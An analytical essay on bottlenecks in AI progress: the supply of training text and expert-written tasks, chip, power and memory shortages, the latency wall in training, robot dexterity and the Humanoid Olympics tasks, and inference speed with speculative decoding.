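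The order of events best fits the view that the scarcest input limits progress. Text became scarce relative to computing power, developers turned to tasks with checkable answers, and suppliers now complain about quality control. The view can also be tested. If it is right, more good expert-written tasks should improve models at once, while more web text should barely help.

An experiment could test that prediction. Researchers would take copies of one model and spend the same amount on each, buying new human text for one, machine-generated tasks for another and expert-written tasks for a third. They would then compare how much each copy improved on work unlike any of the practice tasks. If new text produced the largest gain, the shortage of human text would still be the bottleneck. If generated tasks did as well as expert-written ones, developers would have bypassed that shortage, and if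 only expert-written tasks helped much, expert time would be the new bottleneck. Researchers would need to repeat the test with larger models, since the best mixture changes with scale.

Roberts and colleagues come closest to this, but they compared human text with rewrites of it and left out practice tasks. Laboratories may already have part of the answer. According to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, model developers now train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether the data was worth the price, and have blacklisted some suppliers as a result.

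## Chips, power and memory as limits on computing

Forecasters expected other shortages besides text. The computing used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and in 2024 Epoch AI asked what would end that growth first: too little text, too little electricity, too few chips, or a limit on how fast chips can exchange data.

If the growth continued, the largest training run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵, so this would be a ten-thousandfold increase, about as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

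### Four limits on a training run

| Constraint | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run it would allow, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 gigawatts for one run | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Unavoidable delays as chips exchange results | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

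For power, Epoch AI started from the roughly 40 gigawatts that American data centres could draw in 2024. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Growth of 15% a year, in line with utilities' plans, would bring the total to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Ordinary computing would need about 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company held a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts.

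The 2030 training run would need about 6 gigawatts of power. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 27 megawatts, and the 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but better chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training would together cut the power needed by a factor of 24.

The chip estimate depended on the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside an AI processor to supply data quickly, and on advanced packaging, which joins the two. Shortages of HBM and packaging limited output more than processor manufacturing did. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month in December 2023 to about 34,000 in December 2024. The researchers assumed that chip production would grow by 30–100% a year. In their middle estimate, one training run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, the standard AI chip of the time.

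"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would become the limit first, followed by chips. This conclusion uses the middle of each estimated range. The low estimate for power allows a run only a tenth as large, which would delay the larger run by about 20 months if computing grew fourfold a year.

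Delays limited the supply of power more than cost did. The researchers expected that supplying the chips with electricity would cost about 40% as much as the chips themselves. But new transmission lines took about ten years, transformers took up to two, and new power stations waited five years on average to connect to the grid.

### The latency wall

A model trains in steps. At each one it processes a batch of text and adjusts its parameters, and it can't begin the next step until it has finished. Adding chips makes each step faster only up to a point. The model's layers have to run in order, and the chips must exchange results along the way. (The delay before a finished model answers a user is a separate matter.)

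Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates where this becomes an absolute limit, using a model with 120 layers:

- Each layer needs two exchanges on the way forward through the model and two on the way back, which makes 480 per step. At 9 microseconds each, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds.
- Three months of training therefore has room for about 1.8 billion steps.
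- With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can read about 7 quadrillion tokens in that time.
- The Chinchilla recipe calls for 20 tokens per parameter, so the model can have nearly 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

In general, if *T* is the training time, *B* the batch size, *n* the number of layers and *t* the delay per exchange, the largest number of parameters is:

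*N* = *TB*/(80*nt*)

Buying more chips can't raise the limit because the number of chips doesn't appear in the formula. The researchers call this limit the latency wall.

Training becomes wasteful long before that. Beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic, so expensive chips sit idle much of the time, though a developer could still pay for such a run. Epoch AI expected developers to reach this point in about three years. Its figures suggest nearer four, since the largest known run was 400 times smaller and runs were growing four- to fivefold a year.

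Both thresholds depend on the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size, extra text in a batch improves the model little. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that the useful batch size grows faster than Epoch AI's researchers had assumed. If that holds for very large models, waste would become serious only at about 3 × 10³⁰ operations, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ would avoid it.

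### The forecast two years later

Chip production has grown about as fast as the 2024 analysis allowed. Its assumptions about chip numbers and per-chip improvement imply that the computing power added each year would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the figure for 2025 at 2.7. By the end of that year, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in total, roughly what a single run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need.

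The outlook for power has improved too. In a later report with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4–16 gigawatts. According to Modern Power Systems, the report put total US AI power capacity at about 5 gigawatts and said it could exceed 50 by 2030, well above the 30 allowed for in 2024.

Nobody has tested the latency estimates. If training runs kept growing fourfold a year from 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024, they would have reached about 8 × 10²⁶ in 2026, still only 1/25 of the estimated level at which waste begins. Developers now publish too little to confirm that runs followed this trend.

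Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in the growth of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, because AI companies "simply ran out of GPUs", the processors they train on. A run 100 times larger than GPT-4's would have needed about 800,000 H100s for months, while an Epoch AI researcher estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs in all. Researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to use computing to improve performance. This suggests that the chip shortage delayed larger pretraining runs but did not stop developers from building better models.

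### From processors to power to memory

In 2023, people in the industry named processors and the packaging they needed as the main constraint on computing. Over the next two years, Liberty Times reports, the most discussed limit was electricity for data centres. By early 2026 it was memory.

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said of the bottleneck in computing, "Right now, it's memory chips, but it'll probably be something else tomorrow" (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, also named memory in March. "Right now, it's memory," he said, adding, "It's been power in the past." He still called American energy supplies a potential bottleneck, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026).

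Both men work for large buyers, which gain if suppliers build more. Google also rents computing to other companies, including DeepMind's competitors. The Decoder cites a CNBC report that DeepMind researchers were frustrated by limited access to Google's own AI chips while Google Cloud sold them to Anthropic. Those researchers were short of chips partly because of how Google chose to allocate them.

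The longest forecasts of the memory shortage come from companies that sell memory. In March the chairman of SK Group, which controls the memory maker SK Hynix, said that wafer supply was more than 20% below demand and would take four to five years to catch up, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK Hynix warned again in October that the shortage could last through 2030. The company had just earned an operating profit of about 80% of its quarterly revenue. Customers who expect years of scarcity are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices.

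These claims overlap in time. On 25 February, between Hassabis's remark and Lightcap's, Google's Logan Kilpatrick called computing the underappreciated bottleneck. PC Gamer quotes him guessing that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day. Even 1% a day would multiply the gap 38-fold in a year, so the guess is hard to take literally. In July, Chuang (2026) drew the opposite conclusion in a column for the trade publication DIGITIMES, *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is*.

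Computing and memory are partly the same bottleneck, because AI processors can't work without memory. Power and memory can also both be bottlenecks, but for different companies. One company may have chips in a warehouse and no grid connection to run them, while another has a building with power but not enough chips to fill it.

### Telling a binding constraint from a complaint

Buyers nearly always want more of an input at a lower price, so their complaints are weak evidence of scarcity. Prices are better evidence, because buyers bid most for the part they need to keep everything else running. Contrary Research, a venture capital firm's research arm, reported that the price of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, had risen by more than 600% by February 2026. Estimates vary widely, though. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) in May said that the price of server memory had almost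 doubled. Epoch AI estimated that renting an AI chip cost only about 30% more. Memory was therefore probably the scarcest part, but its price rose far more than the price of the computing it supports.

A severe memory shortage can harm phone makers more than AI developers, partly because AI companies can outbid everyone else. Fortune cites analysts who estimate that servers account for 60–70% of memory demand, up from about 30% before the AI boom. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm Gartner expected PC sales to fall by 10.4% in 2026 and smartphone sales by 8.4%, mainly because of memory prices.

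Falling stocks help confirm the memory shortage that prices suggest. Contrary Research reports that DRAM stocks fell from 9.5 weeks' worth in July 2025 to three weeks' worth in early December. But buyers who fear a shortage may stockpile memory, which runs down suppliers' stocks before anyone has to stop work for lack of memory.

Lead times show how long a shortage could last. New memory factories planned by Samsung and Micron won't start producing until 2028. Large computing clusters typically take one to two years to build, though xAI built one with over 100,000 H100s in 122 days. Meta's planned Hyperion site will take four or five years. Epoch AI argues that longer waits for larger sites will slow the growth of computing.

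The most direct evidence that power is the constraint would be delivered chips sitting idle for lack of electricity, but good figures are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that 12–16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The gap isn't evidence that chips were waiting for power, because the researcher calculated the number running by assuming a delay of three to six months between sale and use. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that its installation time fell from about three months to weeks during 2025. A worsening shortage of powered buildings should have lengthened it.

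TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* mentions July 2026 reports that Meta wanted to sell excess computing capacity. If the reports were right, one of the largest buyers had computing to spare while others were paying more for it.

Grid queues are harder to interpret. A five-year wait is a serious obstacle, but a queue exaggerates demand if companies apply for several connections and plan to use only one. Tracking what gets built helps correct for this. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Power may still have limited growth then, but supply was expanding quickly.

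Contracts and investment are more convincing than forecasts because they commit money. Ganglani reports that customers have signed long-term agreements for more than half of SK Hynix's capacity in 2027 and 2028. The company will spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, a third more than in 2025 but still less than half of one quarter's revenue. Its shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. UBS expects DRAM to remain short until at least the second quarter of 2028. The evidence for a shortage through 2027 is therefore good, but the case for 2030 depends mainly on statements by companies that profit from the shortage.

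### Have the shortages slowed AI?

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most useful measure for this question. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the distance between scores is meaningful. Scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI adds new results.

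OpenAI had the top-scoring model at the end of each of the last three years, and it has disclosed how much data centre power it had on each date. The computing figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

| End of year | OpenAI's power, in gigawatts | OpenAI's computing, in H100-equivalents | Highest index score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 126.2 (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 | 142.7 (o1) |
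| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.7 million | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

OpenAI's power roughly tripled and its computing roughly quadrupled each year, even though people were calling power the bottleneck. The world's AI computing tripled in 2025, while the largest cloud companies raised their capital spending by about 70%. Epoch AI finds that the top index score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards.

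The memory shortage hasn't visibly changed this. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the top score rose from 155.1 to 162.5, a rate of about 15 points a year. But each score is uncertain by two or three points, or roughly two months of progress, so half a year is too short to detect a modest slowdown.

A steady rise in the index also can't show how fast it would have risen with more chips. Without shortages, it might have risen by 18 points a year. The effect of the memory shortage may also come later, because chips that nobody could build in 2026 won't be available for training in 2027.

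Leading developers have also protected themselves by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If their computing quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep that supply growing fourfold, capital spending would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Even so, the researcher doesn't expect a "wall", because steady spending still adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

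The world's computing capacity was doubling every seven months in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If memory or power is slowing AI, the doubling time should lengthen while the price of renting chips keeps rising. If capacity growth slows while rents fall, weak demand or nervous investors would be a better explanation. Growth in the index would also have to slow. If the top score rose by 7 points a year instead of 14, it would be 7 points below trend after a year, enough to stand out from the usual error. To blame computing in particular, researchers would also want to see the developers with the fewest chips fall furthest behind.

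## Can robots handle objects well enough to work?

AI models can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they can't write the answers down with a pencil. Roboticists call this mismatch Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that it was easier to give a computer an adult's skill at checkers than a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving.

In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence, a company that trains models to control robots, gives the usual explanation for the paradox. Human ancestors handled objects every day but rarely had to do calculus, and evolution has made people so good with their hands that they don't notice how hard the work is. They also can't put the skill into words, so the web contains almost no instructions for moving an arm to scrub a pan. On this account, the paradox comes largely from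 a shortage of data and should weaken as robots collect more.

Roboticists once named walking as the main obstacle, and later dexterity and touch. They now also point to reliability, the difficulty of making good hands, and transfer, which means success with objects, places or tasks outside the training data.

### Walking and running

In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record. It had a premapped course and a crew of handlers, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). In August another humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. The winner and several others crashed into a padded barrier after the finish, according to OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). Robots at the same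 games struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026).

Handling objects leaves much less room for error than moving around. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) explain that a robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without harm, but one reaching for a glass can't. Robots also learn movement better than handling in simulation. Ambi Robotics, whose robots sort packages, finds that simulation trains a robot to control its own parts very well but can't reproduce every texture and shape the robot will encounter.

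A robot with fast legs can still be unsafe to stand next to. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, explains that a humanoid keeps its balance by driving its legs with powerful motors. If it falls anyway, the legs swing with all that energy. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass by 2³, or 8, and the energy by at least as much, so the small robots that people stand beside at shows are little evidence that full-sized ones are safe. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from full-sized robots.

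### Brooks's argument about touch

Most of the essay is about hands, and it disputes the lesson Sutton drew from the history of AI. Brooks accepts that learning from large amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but he denies that the systems learned from raw data. Speech systems typically cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using methods telephone engineers developed. Image systems receive pixels in a grid, and their first layers look for the same patterns everywhere in the picture, an idea that came from studies of cats' and monkeys' brains. Language models receive text already divided into tokens. In each case, people had long known how to record the signal and replay it for someone far away, so they knew which parts mattered, but nobody can record and replay touch in this way.

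Brooks thinks dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He describes a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she takes four times as long. Brooks concludes that training robots on video of people's hands, as he says Figure and Tesla do, can't make them dexterous. He expects more than ten years to pass before anyone profits from a humanoid with even minimal dexterity.

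The film supports a weaker conclusion, because the woman did light the match. One of Brooks's readers noted that people who have learned a task with one sense may struggle when they lose it, but a robot could learn the same task from other signals. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and holds a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work needs, and that a machine without touch can't reach into a bag it can't see into and pull out the right object. Touch does seem necessary for the bag task, but his reply doesn't show that it is necessary when a camera can see the fingers.

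### The Humanoid Olympics

That same month, Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, published a set of 15 household tasks, which Brooks cited to support his argument. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson listed what he thought current methods lacked: force feedback at the wrist, control of individual fingers, a sense of touch, and precision better than about 1–3 centimetres. Folding towels needs none of these, so he looked for tasks that do. In the table, "PI" marks the tasks that Physical Intelligence completed within the rules.

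| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Enter by a push door with a round knob | Enter by a self-closing push door with a lever | Enter by a self-closing pull door with a lever (PI) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (PI) | Turn a sock inside out (PI) | Hang a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, and fasten a button |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels (PI) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (PI) | Unlock a door with a key (PI) |
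| Fingertips | Roll a pair of socks | Use a dog-waste bag (PI) | Peel an orange without tools |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge (PI) | Clean peanut butter off its own hand (PI) | Wash a greasy pan (PI) |

A robot had to work by itself and could take up to ten times as long as Holson took. The video had to run at normal speed without cuts. The first robot to do a task won the medal.

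Physical Intelligence published its results on 22 December 2025, about three months later. The company lists 10 completed tasks. Some reports count 11 because they include peeling the orange, which the company did with a metal tool and doesn't count. Two other teams had won bronze medals in the meantime, IHMC Robotics for getting through the round-knob door in 18 seconds in October and Sunday Robotics for rolling the socks.

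In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson recalls expecting the first bronze medals within a month or two, most of the rest over the next six months, and the hardest tasks after a year or a year and a half. His original post gave only two dates. He correctly expected somebody to claim the round-knob door by December, and he put the dress shirt 3–10 years away, which can't come true before 2028. Physical Intelligence's robot was also physically unable to do the shirt task.

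How the robots did the other tasks is more damaging to Holson's premise, and to Brooks's. The robots had no force sensors and only two-fingered grippers. A wrist camera showed the rubber fingers bending as they squeezed, or the knife pressing into the bread, and the model learned to respond to these visual cues. Holson had thought that spreading peanut butter would need force feedback and that turning a sock would need a many-fingered hand. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints his admission that he was wrong about both.

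But the results don't show that the robots are reliable. On average the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has an 89% chance of producing at least one video of a success in three tries (1 − 0.48³). Physical Intelligence also made the lock-and-key task easier by letting the robot pick the key up from a table. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks.

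Brooks's position therefore holds only in a narrower form. Cameras were enough, without touch, for ten tasks, including some that Holson had thought would need force feedback or many-fingered hands. Nobody has measured how many failures a sense of touch would have prevented. Figure, which Brooks had criticised for relying on video, put touch sensors and palm cameras in its next system, Helix 02. Brooks had said before the results came in that anyone could easily think of another fifteen or thirty tasks, so asking for more now wouldn't change his standard.

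Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He still expects a long delay between a video and a product. He points out that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

Holson has also set a harder second round. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, he says robots beat the first round about a year and three months sooner than he expected. One new bronze task is to catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away, and a silver one is to cook and plate an egg sunny side up. The thrown egg is a fair revision by the Lakatos criterion, because Holson names an ability that no earlier task required, fast reaction to a moving object, and so predicts that a robot that can spread peanut butter may still drop the egg. The fried egg adds less, because it mostly combines careful handling with tool use, though a clumsy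 robot will fail it more visibly. If one filmed success is again enough for a medal, neither task will show how often a robot fails.

### How a robot learns from demonstrations

Physical Intelligence uses a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt" into movements of the robot's joints. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from text and pictures, so it can recognise a teapot before it controls an arm. They then train it on recordings of many robots doing many tasks.

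To make the recordings, a person steers the robot by remote control through the same short activity hundreds of times. Suppose *o* is what the cameras show at one moment, *l* is the instruction and *a* is the movement the operator made. In the simplest version, training adjusts the model *f* to make the average of this error as small as possible:

(*a* − *f*(*o*, *l*))²

Finally, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the task they want. Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of recordings for most of Holson's tasks. The model's earlier training on other robot tasks carried over to these new ones. When the company fine-tuned an ordinary vision and language model without that earlier training, that model never completed a task and got 9% of the way on average.

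With this method, if the robot's hand drifts slightly, the cameras show a scene the operator never recorded, and the model's next movement is likely to be worse. Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence therefore added recordings of the robot's own attempts and of people stepping in to correct it. This roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. A 48% failure rate would have to halve six times to fall below 1%.

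A change of setting causes a similar problem. Holson says the robots he admired might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step toward coping with such changes seems to take about ten times as much data. Nine hours of recording would become 90 and then 900, or about five months of full-time work for one task. Rivière and Denain report, for example, that Google DeepMind's shoelace-tying robot succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, but only 40% of the time on a messy version after 3,000.

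How much data a model needs depends on whether it can combine what it has learned. Ten kinds of sock, ten tables and ten kinds of lighting make 1,000 combinations. A model that had to see every combination would need 1,000 sets of recordings, but one that could learn each sock, table and light separately might need only 30. Bedroom tidying gives some grounds for optimism. Physical Intelligence trained an earlier model, π0.5, on data from around 104 homes, and in homes it had never seen, it did almost as well as a model trained in those homes.

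### The robot data gap

Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, has put the gap between the data available to language models and to robots at 100,000 years. The figure is roughly how long a person would need to read the language models' data. Fifteen trillion tokens is about 12 trillion words, which would take about 95,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without stopping.

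A fleet of robots could in principle make up that time quickly. If 10,000 robots each worked 20 hours a day, they would log 100,000 years of activity in about 12 years, and 100,000 robots would do it in 14 months. Goldberg proposes something similar, which is to use conventional engineering to build robots useful enough to sell, and to collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics does this with its sorting machines. But after a robot has sorted a million parcels, sorting more adds little data about handling other objects, such as socks, so the total hours overstate what a fleet would contribute.

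Another reply is that robots can learn from video of people, which is plentiful. Physical Intelligence published research in December 2025 on how this ability emerges as models grow. Brooks's objection applies here, since video doesn't record how hard a person is pressing. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because nobody knows how many hours of robot work are as useful for training as a year of reading. Goldberg's figure gives a sense of the gap's scale, but it can't be used to predict when the gap will close.

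### What robots do outside the laboratory

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks on a five-level scale. They considered any type of robot that worked without human control.

| Level | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments shown | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills shown, under severe constraints | Connecting cables in a PC case; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out trash |
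| Validated in lab | Most skills shown, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use of proven value | Picking varied items in warehouses; navigating underwater |

Eleven of the tasks are mainly about handling objects, and only one, warehouse picking, has reached production. Amazon's Vulcan arm takes books, bottles and bags of sweets from storage at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't manage an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems work more than 99% of the time. Warehouses make the job easier because their owners can arrange them around the robot.

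No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad. The furniture robot positioned one type of plank while a person drove the screws.

Laundry is in commercial use but still ranks below production because robots' success varies with the item. DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business customers in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. But towels are much alike. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans.

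Rivière and Denain conclude that the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to use learned skills in new tasks and settings. Most demonstrations show a robot that has trained for one task in one setting, so Rivière and Denain advise readers to assume no transfer unless the makers show it. A factory can use a robot with this limit, but a household can't retrain its robot every time it buys a new pan.

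They don't consider speed the main obstacle, even though robots are typically 3–10 times slower than people, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That argument holds only for the faster robots. One that is three times slower does nearly seven hours' worth of human work in a day, but one that is ten times slower does two. (How quickly a robot must react to its surroundings is a separate question.)

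### Deployments in 2026

Robots that work for paying customers still get human help. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a laundry robot that ran without help 92% of the time and a warehouse robot that packed 165 items an hour. At 92% autonomy, one remote operator could look after at most 12 robots, and fewer if two ever needed help at once. That may be profitable, but customers would still be paying for human labour.

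Humanoids have done less. The *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*, from the market research company New Market Pitch, credits Agility Robotics' Digit with the most commercial work. By April, Digit had moved more than 100,000 storage bins for the logistics firm GXO. A person moving one bin a minute would move 100,000 in about 1,670 hours, less than a working year. The battery maker CATL makes a stronger claim, that its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. That would be a hard task done to a useful standard, but the figures are CATL's own.

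The second half of the year brought more robots but little evidence of better handling. Fortune (2026) reports that over 2,000 humanoids took part in the August games in Beijing, and that in July the United States announced a ban on imports of new foreign-made humanoids. Since China makes most of the world's humanoids, American buyers could now find them scarce for reasons unrelated to how well the robots handle objects.

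Homes remain much harder. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its figure from Stanford's AI Index. Physical Intelligence's robots had a much lower failure rate of 48% on Holson's tasks, but they had trained for the tasks they attempted.

Robots' hands also limit the work they can do. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence say that a lack of intelligence has held robots back more than hardware has, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. But hardware was the reason the company missed two gold medals. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange by itself. In April a Chinese company, Xingdong Era, claimed that its robot had peeled one by hand, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026).

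A better hand also has to last. Brooks writes that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, which is why two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s, are still standard. Holson once worked on a robot with a simple gripper on one arm and a hand with 22 separately controlled movements on the other. Keeping the hand's cables tight was so difficult that he mostly used the gripper.

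Physical Intelligence expects the bottleneck to move from basic skills to planning as the skills improve. Tests by Anthropic suggest that this hasn't happened yet for most tasks. When a general model supervised a robot's movements, the pair did worse than the robot's own model alone. With the best supervisors, the pair came close to matching the robot's model, and these supervisors helped with tasks that it couldn't do by itself.

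### A trial that would settle it

Robots can now walk well enough, but walking safely among people is still unsolved. Developers got robots to do most of Holson's tasks without force sensing or many-fingered hands, so the bottleneck for household robots is now transfer and reliability. Brooks's claim about touch still holds for work hidden from cameras, and strong, durable fingers are still scarce.

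Existing tests can't show how far transfer has come. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that RoboArena, a service that compares robot models, asks volunteers to judge two models at a time and turns the results into a ranking. The ranking shows which models are better, but not whether any of them is good enough for a customer. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* adds that some teams volunteered as judges but often didn't finish their assigned comparisons. The Robot Report's *AGIBOT holds World Challenge 2026 to see how AI models perform* (2026) mentions that new humanoid benchmarks are coming from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the American standards agency NIST.

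A convincing trial would take place in homes that an independent team chose after the developers had finished training the robot. The team would film every run without cuts and publish every failure, including each time a remote operator helped. Rivière and Denain think that laundry and cleaning at better than 90% reliability would create a large market for a $20,000 robot. Twenty-nine runs without a failure would show with reasonable confidence that a robot meets the 90% standard, because a robot that succeeded only 90% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of such a streak. A 99% standard would require about 300 runs without a failure. The runs should be spread over many homes, since ten successes in one kitchen are weak evidence that the robot will succeed in another.

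The team could test Brooks's claim at the same time by training two versions of the robot on the same hours of demonstrations, one with touch sensors and one without. Some tasks should be out of the cameras' view, such as finding keys in a bag. If both versions did equally well on the other tasks, developers would have good reason to leave touch sensors out of robots whose cameras can see what they're handling.

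The pattern of failures would identify the current bottleneck. If robots did much worse in the new homes than in the homes they trained in, the bottleneck would still be transfer. If they did equally well in both but stalled at 80%, it would be reliability. If most failures involved sleeves, buttons and peel, it would be the hands.

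## Does response time hold AI systems back?

A slow robot can make up for its pace by working longer hours, but a robot that notices a falling glass too late can't. People who name slow responses as the bottleneck are talking about latency, the delay between an input and the system's response. (The latency wall described earlier limits training, whereas this delay affects finished models.)

### Why text takes time

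A language model writes one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. If those take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, each read takes 12.5 milliseconds, so one user gets at most 80 tokens a second. Faster arithmetic wouldn't raise that limit, because the chip already spends most of its time waiting for data.

Reasoning before answering makes the user wait longer, about a minute for 5,000 tokens at that speed. Providers also batch requests so that one read of the parameters can produce the next token for many users at once. This makes each token cheaper, but large batches slow down each user's text.

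The choice of provider can matter more than the choice of model. Digital Today reports a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which gave Kimi K2.6, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, 10,000 tokens to read and timed a 500-token answer. The official Kimi service took 163.7 seconds, while Cerebras, a company that makes chips for fast inference, took 5.6 seconds. At Cerebras's measured speed of 981 tokens a second, generating the 500 tokens takes about half a second, so the rest of the 5.6 seconds was probably spent reading the input and reasoning.

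### Faster text and what it costs

Speculative decoding uses the processor's idle time. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than generating one. When the large model rejects a token, it substitutes its own and discards the rest of the draft.

The rejection rule keeps the quality the same. If the small model gives a word a probability of 60% and the large model gives it 30%, the large model accepts that word only half the time. It chooses replacements in a way that corrects for the remaining difference. As *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains, the text follows the large model's own probabilities however poor the drafts are. Poor drafts only make it slower. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, independently of the others, a draft of *k* tokens yields on average this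 many tokens per pass:

(1 − *a*^(*k*+1))/(1 − *a*)

With five drafted tokens, the model produces 3.7 tokens per pass if *a* is 0.8, but only 2 if *a* is 0.5. The speed-up is smaller than this because drafting takes time too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a speed-up of 1.9 to 3 times for a recent large model.

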